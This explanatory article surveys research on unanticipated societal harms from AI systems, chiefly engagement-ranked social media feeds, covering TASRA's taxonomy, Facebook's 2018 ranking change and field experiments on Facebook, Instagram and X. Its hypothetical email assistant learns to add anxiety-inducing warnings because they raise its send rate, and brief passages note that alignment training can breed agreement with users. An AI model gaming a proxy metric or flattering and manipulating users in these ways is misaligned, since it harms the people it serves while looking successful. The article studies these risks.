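# Unanticipated political and cultural harms from well-intended AI systems

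## What an unanticipated societal harm is

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now choose which posts people see on social media, answer their questions, redraft their emails and help governments decide which benefit claims look doubtful. An unanticipated societal harm is damage to a society's politics or culture that such a system causes but its makers neither wanted nor foresaw. One possible example is a social media feed that drifts towards angrier posts because anger attracts clicks. Another is a writing assistant that leads millions of people to write alike. Nobody sets out to persuade anyone in either case. Propaganda campaigns and fake recordings of politicians are misuse, which is a separate subject even when the damage looks much the same.

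### Accident and intent

Catalogues of AI risk often sort harms by what people meant to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It defines systemic risks as those that result when highly capable general-purpose AI spreads widely across society and the economy, so a harm can belong in this category even if nobody meant to cause it and the software had no fault. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from the published literature, codes each risk by who or what causes it and whether the cause is intentional. It consistently codes misuse risks as caused by humans intentionally, and codes false or misleading information mostly as caused by AI systems without intent.

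In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) divide societal harms more finely, by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a single group, and whether they acted deliberately. They ask five yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and the first "no" determines the type of harm.

| Question | Type of harm if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one identifiable group mainly accountable for the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
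| Do its creators expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Do they intend harm to anyone? | Wilful indifference |
| Do they act for a state? | Criminal weaponization (if yes, state weaponization) |

Diffusion of responsibility covers events such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. No single firm had built the system that failed. "Bigger than expected" covers harms of scale. Critch and Russell give the example of a chatbot that persuades someone to spend a lunch break in Central Park. That person would have a pleasant walk, but a million copies giving the same advice on the same day would cause a crush.

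*TASRA* illustrates "worse than expected" with a story about an imaginary email assistant. A company with over a billion users releases a tool that drafts replies and privately explains to each user why the draft is a good idea. The tool learns from feedback, counting a success each time a user sends the suggested message. People send the suggestion more often when the explanation makes them a little nervous, for instance by mentioning that a friend might take offence, so the software learns to give more such warnings. Over some years, a large part of the population grows anxious about writing to one another, keeps more secrets and takes offence more easily. The company designed none of this, and its staff later wish they had occasionally asked users how they felt about their email.

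A harm can begin as unanticipated and continue through wilful indifference, because "unanticipated" describes what the makers knew at a particular time. In its first year, the email company has made an honest mistake. If an employee then notices the pattern, perhaps through the company's own research, and managers keep the feature because it is profitable, the harm is no longer unanticipated, even though the software and the damage are the same.

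### Harm to a person and harm to a society

Critch and Russell count harms to individuals as societal once they are sufficiently widespread, so a million separate frauds would qualify. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, requires more than widespread harm to individuals. It defines sociopolitical risks as risks to *collective self-determination*, a society's ability to reach shared judgements about its problems and act on them through institutions that answer to the public. This ability has a social part and a political part. People must be able to form, dispute and revise their beliefs without systematic distortion, and institutions must register what people want, turn it into decisions and answer for the results. A risk is sociopolitical if it damages either part or the connection between them.

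One example is a hypothetical government agency that invites public comments on a proposed rule. It verifies every commenter's identity, so fraud is rare, but most commenters now write with an AI assistant. Officials used to take a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cared about the subject and knew it well. They no longer can, because most letters are now long and well argued. Each submission is honest and no commenter is harmed, but the agency has become worse at learning what the public thinks.

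In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, an earlier draft from February 2026, the same group argued that such risks persist even if researchers solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want from it. By March they had dropped part of that claim. They now argue that some of these risks come from alignment methods themselves, since a model trained to satisfy its users may learn to agree with them. The definition is therefore a proposal that is still changing. The harms it describes are also hard to measure, because empirical studies measure narrower things, such as opinions on a policy or the slant of a feed, and any conclusion from those about a society's capacity to govern itself is an inference.

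### Proxy objectives and feedback loops

The email assistant went wrong because the company built it to maximize a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what a system's makers want. The company wanted helpful drafts, but the software could count only how many drafts people sent. Social media companies face the same problem, and they usually use *engagement-based ranking*, which orders posts by how likely people are to click, like, share or comment on them.

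Researchers can measure how far the proxy strays from its target. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held, such as tradition or care for others, with the values expressed by posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Among those posts, the values the algorithm promoted had a slightly negative correlation with users' own, at −0.15. That correlation is weak, but it should be positive if the system is meant to show people what they value.

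Epstein and colleagues suspect a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output changes people or data, which then change the system's later output. People sometimes reply to a post because they object to it. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so an angry reply can bring more of the objectionable material, which draws further replies. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tested this causally. If the loop exists, the eventual effect may be larger or smaller than the original error, because a slight bias in what people react to can grow with each round or die out if users get bored.

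### Opinions, hostility and extremity

People who say that a feed or a chatbot "polarizes" its users may mean several things. Lelkes (2016), in *Mass Polarization*, examined how differently scholars had defined and measured polarization even for the American public as a whole. Distinguishing between issue attitudes, affective polarization and extremism clears up much of the confusion.

*Issue attitudes* are opinions on particular policies or events, such as immigration or the war in Ukraine. *Affective polarization* is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers commonly measure it with a "feeling thermometer". Someone who gives their own party 80 degrees out of 100 and the rival party 30 has a gap of 50. The *extremism* of a post or a person's views is their distance from the political centre on a stated scale.

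Studies often find a change in one kind of political attitude but not in others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a seven-week experiment on X users in 2023. Switching users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed moved their opinions on policies and current events in a conservative direction, but had no significant effect on affective polarization or on which party they said they supported. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, found roughly the reverse on Facebook. News from outlets on the opposing side reduced hostility towards the other party, but he found no evidence that the outlets' leanings changed political opinions. A report that an algorithm "did not polarize users" can therefore be accurate but omit a change in their opinions about a war, for example.

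The term "extremism" needs particular care because each study defines it differently. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, had readers rate each tweet from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), and took its distance from zero as its partisanship. This measures the content of tweets and does not directly measure the views of the people who read them. In the YouTube experiments of *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), "ideologues" are respondents in the lowest or highest third of a scale of policy attitudes, so two thirds of any sample are ideologues, including many people whom few would call extreme.

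### How large a small effect is

To compare effects measured on different scales, researchers usually express them in *standard deviations* (SDs). The SD measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. An effect in SDs is the difference between the average answer of people who received the treatment and that of people who did not, divided by the SD. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 20, an effect of 0.1 SD is a difference of 2 points.

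Effects this small are negligible for one person but can matter across a population. Gauthier and colleagues combined all their questions on policy and current events into one index, and switching to the algorithmic feed moved it by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, about 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

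A small shift in a population's average can matter more at the edges of the distribution. For example, if an attitude is normally distributed among 10 million people, about 2.3% of them, or some 228,000, are more than 2 standard deviations (SD) above the average. If that is the threshold for being extreme and everyone moves up by 0.1 SD, the share above the original threshold rises to about 2.9%. That is roughly 60,000 more people, an increase of about a quarter. With a threshold of 3 SD, the group is much smaller but grows by well over a third.

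The 60,000 people who join the extreme group were already close to its boundary and moved no further than anyone else. At the opposite end of the scale, the same shift takes about 49,000 people out of the extreme group, so the total number of extremists hardly changes. Many more people cross a boundary that lies in the middle of the scale. If the average had marked the boundary between opposing and supporting a measure, support would rise from 50% to 54%, a gain of 400,000 people, which is enough to decide many referendums.

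The example assumes that the shift is the same for everyone and that it lasts, but real effects may be uneven and temporary. Gauthier and colleagues concluded that the effect on views of the Trump investigations was concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters, so a uniform shift would understate the change in that group and overstate it elsewhere. Attitudes can also change without moving the average. If their spread grows by 5% around the same average, about 113,000 more people land beyond 2 SD at one end or the other, but a study that reports only averages would show no effect. Seven weeks of data are also too few to show whether 0.12 SD would grow, hold or fade over several years. After switching the algorithm off, users kept following the political activist accounts it had led them to, which is some reason to expect the effect to persist. The example also assumes a bell curve, which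 tends to fit survey answers worst in the tails, the part of the curve the example relies on most.

### Why such harms stay hidden

A person whose opinion moves by 2 points on a 100-point scale cannot notice the change, because their answers might vary that much from one day to another. Critch and Russell compare this with lead in food, where the amount in any one meal is imperceptible but the damage to mental health accumulates slowly across a population. Asking people whether they enjoyed their meals could not have revealed that damage. Companies track user satisfaction closely, but it cannot reveal small shifts in opinion for the same reason.

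Bias in a chatbot is harder to challenge than a false newspaper story, which rival papers can publicly dispute. Conversations with an AI system are private, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observe, and there is no common forum in which people can contest a bias that runs through millions of them. People who receive the same slanted answer will probably never find out that others did too.

Even someone who watches the whole population has trouble telling which changes an AI system caused. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) describes the effects of AI as spread widely and unevenly across society, and hard to separate from those of other technologies and social changes. The X experiment ran while the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine were in the news, and American opinion on both could have moved that summer regardless of the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues could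 isolate the feed's effect only because they had assigned people to feeds at random. For most product changes, outsiders can see no such comparison.

Evidence of unanticipated harm tends to arrive after people have adopted a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that almost a billion people already use general-purpose AI, and it describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Those that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data leave the public exposed.

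## How ranking by engagement favours extreme content

Engagement-based ranking can push extreme posts up a feed even if most readers prefer milder ones. People with strong views tend to like and share more than others, so the posts they favour rise, and posts near the top get more attention from everyone. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues modelled this feedback loop mathematically, measured how people behave at each step and then ran the whole loop with human participants (*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, 2026).

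### The loop, step by step

The model places readers and news articles on the same five-point scale, from −2 (extreme left) through 0 (centre) to +2 (extreme right). Readers arrive one at a time. Each looks at a ranked list of N articles, clicks on one and may then like or share it. The software updates the ranking after every reader, so each person's choices affect what the next one sees.

Which article a reader clicks on depends partly on *position bias*, the tendency to click on whatever is near the top. The model represents this with a number β: an article is β times as likely to get a click as an otherwise identical article one place below it. The choice also depends on politics. C(n) is the probability that this reader would pick an article with article n's political stance if position made no difference. If r(n) is the article's rank, with 1 at the top, the probability of a click on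 it is

P(n) = β^(N − r(n)) · C(n) / Σ β^(N − r(m)) · C(m)

where the sum runs over every article m in the list and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

D'Ignazi and colleagues estimated these quantities in May and June 2025 with 432 American participants, who saw ten articles in random order on each of four topics: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Their value for β was 1.09, which makes the top article of ten about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the same article at the bottom. An article's politics mattered more than its position. Centrists chose centrist articles about twice as often as chance would predict, and people at the extremes chose articles of their own stance about one and a half times as often. At this β, an article that a reader finds twice as attractive for its politics is about as likely to be clicked as a rival eight places above it.

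The loop also depends on people with extreme views being more likely to engage with an article after clicking on it. About 50% of extreme-left and 47% of extreme-right participants said they would like or share the article they had opened, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

The software then turns clicks, likes and shares into popularity scores and puts the most popular articles at the top. Each article has separate scores for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers. Two settings determine how much one reader's behaviour adds to a score. The engagement reward, η (eta), is the bonus for a like or share. Personalization, λ (lambda), is how much the software ignores readers from other groups.

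| What the reader does | Added to the score in the reader's own group | Added to the score in each other group |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Clicks, then likes or shares | 1 + η | (1 − λ)(1 + η) |

When λ is 0, everyone's behaviour counts equally and everyone sees the same list. When λ is 1, each group's list depends only on its own members' behaviour.

Suppose everyone sees the same ranked list, and each article's score is its number of clicks plus η times the number of people who clicked and then liked or shared it. A centrist article has 100 clicks, and 35 of those people (35%) liked or shared it. An extreme article has 80 clicks, and 40 of those people (50%) liked or shared it. If η is 0, only clicks count, and the centrist article leads by 100 to 80. If η is 100, the centrist article scores 100 + 100 × 35 = 3,600 and the extreme one scores 80 + 100 × 40 = 4,080, so the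 extreme article ranks first although fewer people chose to read it. The order reverses as soon as η exceeds 4.

The extreme article then appears higher in the list, so position bias leads more moderate readers to click on it, and some of them like or share it too. Personalization also removes clicks that would otherwise keep extreme articles lower in the list. The right-wing list, for instance, no longer reflects clicks by centrists and left-wing readers.

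The reversal depends entirely on the gap between 35% and 50%. If both articles had the same rate of likes and shares, η would multiply both scores by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. Whether a given platform has such a gap has to be measured, and the answer may depend on what "extreme" means. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a field experiment in which an exploratory analysis found more engagement with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile partisan or anti-democratic posts than with moderate political ones. This finding and the reversal can both be right, because hostility is not the same as distance from the centre. But ranking by engagement may favour political posts in general more reliably than the harshest ones.

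### Running the loop with people

In their second experiment, D'Ignazi and colleagues recruited 1,534 people and let the rankings change as they clicked. Some participants saw a neutral list, shared by everyone and ranked by clicks alone (λ = 0, η = 0). Others saw a fully personalized list with a large engagement reward (λ = 1, η = 100). For each topic, the researchers ran each version three times from a random starting order, with about 250 participants per run.

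In the neutral version, centrist articles rose to an average position of 2.4 out of 10, while extreme-left articles averaged 6.0 and extreme-right ones 7.7. So ranking by popularity alone did not favour the extremes. In the other version, extreme-right articles averaged 3.2 on the right-wing list, ahead of everything else. Extreme-left articles rose to 4.1 on the left-wing list, but moderate-left articles (3.3) and centrist ones (3.9) still ranked above them. Left-wing and right-wing participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly at the expense of centrist news. Centrists' choices did not change significantly.

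The clicked articles were further from the centre on all four topics, though the difference was not statistically significant for climate change. The gap between what left-wing and right-wing participants read widened on every topic except gender policies. Extremity rose most on vaccination, as the model had predicted from the first experiment.

That prediction matters because models of this kind are easy to fit once the results are known. Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Social Physics* that many combinations of parameters can reproduce the same pattern, so a good fit does not show which mechanism produced the pattern. They recommend testing models on data that were not used to fit them. D'Ignazi and colleagues did this, although both experiments used the same kind of interface and participants from the same recruitment site.

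The experiment measured what people read but not what they thought afterwards, and someone who opens a more extreme article may be unmoved or even repelled by it. Experiments on real platforms have measured attitudes, with mixed results.

It also tested the engagement reward and personalization only together, so it cannot show that the reward favours extreme content without personalization. In the simulations, each had an effect alone, and the effect of personalization was larger. Clicks within a run are not independent, because each depends on a ranking that earlier clicks produced, and three runs per version are too few for a comparison of whole runs to reach statistical significance. The pattern did hold when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50.

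D'Ignazi and colleagues define extreme content broadly. They took each article's stance from Ground News, a website that classifies news outlets, and merged its "Left" and "Far Left" categories into extreme left, doing the same on the right. Much of this "extreme" content is therefore ordinary partisan journalism, and participants often judged it to be moderate. Many people who called themselves moderate in general took a strong position on one of the four topics, so the active readers were not always committed extremists.

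The 20% figure comes from a list of ten articles about one event, so it cannot be applied to a real platform's feed. Facebook (2021) describes a system that scores more than 1,000 posts per user per day by predicting whether the user will like, share or otherwise respond to each. Most of those posts have nothing to do with politics. D'Ignazi and colleagues suspect that the real effect could be larger, because their participants could not comment and could respond to each article only once.

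### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The experiment used the same articles regardless of the ranking, but on a real platform, publishers and politicians can see which posts do well and write more like them. The best-documented case followed a change Facebook made to its News Feed in 2018. Much of the evidence comes from the Facebook Papers, more than 1,300 internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen made available. Journalists have since published some of them, and the list in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, includes a note on how political parties responded to the change.

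On 11 January 2018, Facebook announced that it would prioritize "meaningful" interactions between people. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) promised more posts from friends and family, more posts that started conversations, and fewer from publishers and businesses. He also said Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting, so the company had foreseen at least the crudest way to exploit the new system. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected users to spend less time on the site.

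Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe another motive in their Wall Street Journal report, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and Facebook's staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

Facebook had little more than a month to decide how to score "meaningful" interactions. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, it surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries and studied how extra likes and comments affected how much people posted. Under the resulting scale, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, with at least about five different words, earned 30. Facebook then reduced the points for interactions between people who were not close, multiplying by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

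Before any such discount, a holiday photo with 500 likes would score 500 points. A post with 100 likes and 20 significant comments would score 700, whether the comments were congratulations or insults. D'Ignazi and colleagues compare the change to raising both of their settings, since it gave more weight to active engagement and less to strangers. They claim only that the direction matches.

The change did some of what Facebook wanted. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Posts shared by close connections were also more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But many users told Facebook that summer that their feeds had got worse.

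In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were now doing best. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If every comment had qualified for 30 points, together they would have counted as much as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed had trouble finding readers for its articles on animals and self-care. Peretti had a commercial interest in the algorithm, but a Facebook researcher who examined BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers that November found that links whose posts attracted more negative comments also got more clicks.

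### What parties told Facebook

In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported on conversations with political parties in the European Union. Several parties said the change to Facebook's algorithm had made politics worse. Engagement with positive posts and policy posts had dropped dramatically, so they were publishing far more negative material. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. According to Hagey and Horwitz, some parties said they had shifted their policy positions towards ones that did better on Facebook.

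Parties complained about posts they had chosen to write because they were competing for the same space in people's feeds. All of them might have preferred a politer campaign, but any party that became polite alone would have lost reach to the others. Tuning a language model to win votes or likes can cause a similar drift toward extreme content, even without a human strategist.

Confederation, a Polish far-right party, seems to have benefited from ranking by engagement. Its head of social media called the system a "hate algorithm" but said his party was good at emotional messages, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2021). Confederation won 7% of the vote within about a year of its founding, and he gave Facebook about 70% of the credit.

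If the parties' accounts are accurate, ranking can affect politics without changing any user's mind. A party that adopts harsher language or a different policy presents it to all voters, including those who never use Facebook. Experiments that assign users to different feeds would miss this effect, because both groups are exposed to the same parties.

### Facebook's reply and the limits of the documents

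Facebook's spokespeople denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. Andy Stone said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Dani Lever argued that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarization, polarization would be rising wherever Facebook is popular, and that it is not. These are reasonable answers to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarization, but they do not address the internal report's narrower claim that the change had given parties a reason to attack one another.

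The company also told Metz that the change was not a "sea change", since the feed had already taken account of likes, comments and shares. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* gives this some support. It reports that emoji reactions had counted five times as much as likes since 2017, so part of the incentive predated the 2018 announcement.

The documents show that parties made these complaints and that Facebook's staff took them seriously, but they cannot show that the algorithm caused the change in campaigning. The Polish figure is one unnamed team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that has turned negative has a reason to blame someone else. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, compared the complaints with Polish parties' public posts. He found that negative posts became more likely to attract many shares after 2018, which supports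 the claim about incentives. But the opposition party Civic Platform appeared to turn negative in 2015, after losing an election, and the main page of the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018. Batorski covered only official pages, and much of the political fighting happened elsewhere.

Other events in the same years make it hard to isolate the effect of Facebook's ranking change. Hagey and Horwitz cite research by Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, which found a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months. That period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, before the ranking changed. There was also no comparison group, because a party posts to all its followers at once, so nobody could observe what the same party would have written under the old ranking.

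Data from outside the company show a shift around this time, though not exactly the one the parties described. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that about 1,100 American users followed. In the first year after the change, the political share of these posts was 15.5% higher than earlier trends predicted, and after four years it was 22.1% higher. If the share started at 18%, the average for the whole study, the first-year rise would be about 3 percentage points. The number of political posts barely changed, so the share rose because there were fewer posts about other things.

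Non-political pages may have posted less as their audiences shrank. This is more likely than Zaman and colleagues' suggestion that the new ranking filtered out non-political posts that drew little engagement, because their data record what pages published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone. The study provides no evidence that American pages published more political content, and it did not measure whether that content became nastier. Elections and the pandemic may also have affected the trend.

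In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues tracked American engagement with 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020. All four researchers also worked on the D'Ignazi model. They found two periods in which liberals and conservatives diverged further in the news they engaged with and the average quality of that news fell. They link these periods to two News Feed updates, but their evidence for the link is the timing. Kevin Reuning's team studied local party pages in the United States and found that, by early 2019, shares of local Republican parties' posts had roughly doubled relative to those of Democratic ones. In comments published in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, Reuning said the timing fitted Facebook's change but that no one could identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

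In spring 2020, Facebook stopped boosting posts about politics and health based on how far it expected people to reshare them, after tests showed that the change reduced the spread of false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce "meaningful" interactions. By then the company knew about the side effect and was deciding how much engagement to give up to reduce it. Facebook also cut the value of an "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5 and then, by October 2020, to zero. A year later, Confederation's head of social media said the party had not noticed much difference.

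## What field experiments on social media feeds have found

Field experiments directly test whether ranking changes what people on a real platform think, a question left open by complaints from political parties and experiments with lists of ten articles. Researchers randomly assign users to different versions of their own feeds, then compare the groups' survey answers. On Facebook and Instagram, replacing the algorithm had no detectable effect on political attitudes. But on X, switching the algorithm on shifted opinions about current events, and moving hostile posts up or down the feed changed how people felt about the opposing party.

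### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a series of experiments during the 2020 US presidential election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs. But their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably differ from those of people who kept the algorithmic feed.

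Other experiments in the project reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts. Neither change affected political attitudes, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Andrew Guess.

A further result from the same project appeared in July 2026, and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), describes it in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Olivier Bergeron-Boutin's team studied nearly 16,000 consenting users and, for half of them, removed posts by sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. Over three months, those users' exposure to these sources fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes changed on either platform, including belief in false claims and polarization.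 Rizoiu points out that the reduction was small in absolute terms, at only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Meta changed its algorithm while these experiments were running. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* describes them as aiming to slow viral content and moderate more inflammatory posts. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures, even though the measures altered the feed used for comparison.

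Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Readers could conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. Using a separate dataset of links shared on Facebook, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy content fell by about 24% after the election, when the emergency measures were in place.

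As a rough calculation, suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the algorithmic feed 59. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic figure by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, and the algorithmic feed would have contained 22% fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed instead of 41% fewer. This probably overstates the correction, because the experiment had been running for almost six weeks before the election. Bagchi and colleagues also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and they acknowledge that the two periods do not align perfectly.

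Their criticism weakens the finding about exposure more than the finding about attitudes. If the measures left the algorithmic feed with unusually little untrustworthy content, the two groups differed more than usual in how much of it they saw, and their attitudes still did not diverge. But the measures may also have removed inflammatory posts that would have made users of the algorithmic feed more hostile. The experiment therefore compares a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had deliberately restrained. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results.

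Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Meta has not disclosed when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. According to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, Meta funded the 2023 study and supplied 12 co-authors but had no right to approve the paper before publication. The project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission".

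### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues studied X without the platform's help. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Because participants had started on different feeds, the study could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

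Switching the feed algorithm on shifted issue attitudes by 0.12 SD in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Conservative policy priorities, such as immigration and crime, rose by 0.11 SD, and pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine rose by 0.12 SD. Switching the algorithm off moved the overall index by 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero and, if anything, also conservative. Sample size does not explain the difference. About 3,760 people took part in the switching-off comparison, three times as many as in the switching-on comparison, so an equal and opposite effect would have been easy to detect.

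The raw figures for all four groups show the asymmetry more clearly.

| Feed before the study | Feed during the study | Trump investigations unacceptable | No positive view of Zelensky | Follow a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
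| Algorithmic | Chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

Only the people who used the chronological feed throughout ended up with distinctly different views. Those who switched the algorithm on ended up with views close to those of its existing users. This would be expected if the algorithm changes opinions fairly quickly and the change lasts. It could also be a coincidence, because people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who keep the default.

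### How the effect could outlast the algorithm

To see what the algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed. Posts from news organizations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed, making up about 11% of posts instead of 27%. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, making up about 27% instead of 22%. Conservative posts were 20% more common and liberal ones 3% more common. Entertainment posts were also more common, and the average post in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as the average post in the other feed.

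Users could then follow the accounts they had discovered. Among the 2,387 participants who let the researchers see which accounts they followed, those who had switched the algorithm on were 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so each new follow also changes that feed.

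The researchers checked this by looking at participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study, even for people who were using the algorithm instead. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts and 28% more from conservative activists than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. There was no such difference before the study. In the other experiment, people who switched the algorithm off did not noticeably change which accounts they followed, so they kept sources the algorithm may have helped them find.

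If this explanation is right, the Facebook and Instagram result is less reassuring than it seems. Most of those users had presumably spent years with an algorithmic feed before the experiment. Researchers could test whether the algorithm's effects wear off by switching users to a chronological feed for three months, but they couldn't test whether it had affected them in the first place.

Nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the explanation combines results from people who started using it with results from a different group who stopped. Gauthier and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive because only 599 people supplied feeds at the end.

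### How far the X result extends

The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on is based on about 1,200 people who had previously chosen to avoid it. They were slightly older than other participants, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data so that the two groups matched on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But reweighting cannot adjust for unmeasured traits. For example, people who make an effort to control their feed might react more strongly to losing that control.

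The opinions of Republicans and Independents moved, while those of Democrats hardly did. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably, but the pattern makes sense if people are most open to messages that suit their existing views. The overall balance of left and right in the feed does not seem to have been the main cause, since the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts only from 52.4% to 54.2% among Republicans and Independents. It also promoted activists from a user's own side more strongly and showed far fewer news reports. Either change might have mattered more, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

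X was also an unusual platform in the summer of 2023. Elon Musk had bought it less than a year earlier, and he endorsed Trump about a year later. Earlier research had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before he owned it, so his preferences may not explain the result. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might leave average opinion unchanged while pushing some users left and others right.

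### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between feeds changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed one kind of content and left X's ranking otherwise intact in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published this experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

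Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their "For you" feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. They made up 10.6% of what participants saw during the first three days, when the extension changed nothing. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

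The 1,256 participants rated the opposing party on a feeling thermometer. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by 2.11 degrees, and seeing more lowered them by 2.48 degrees. Both effects were only just statistically significant (confidence intervals 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17). Together they are stronger evidence than either alone, because they went in opposite directions, as the hypothesis predicted. Participants probably were not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% noticed no change to their feed and the others guessed wrongly.

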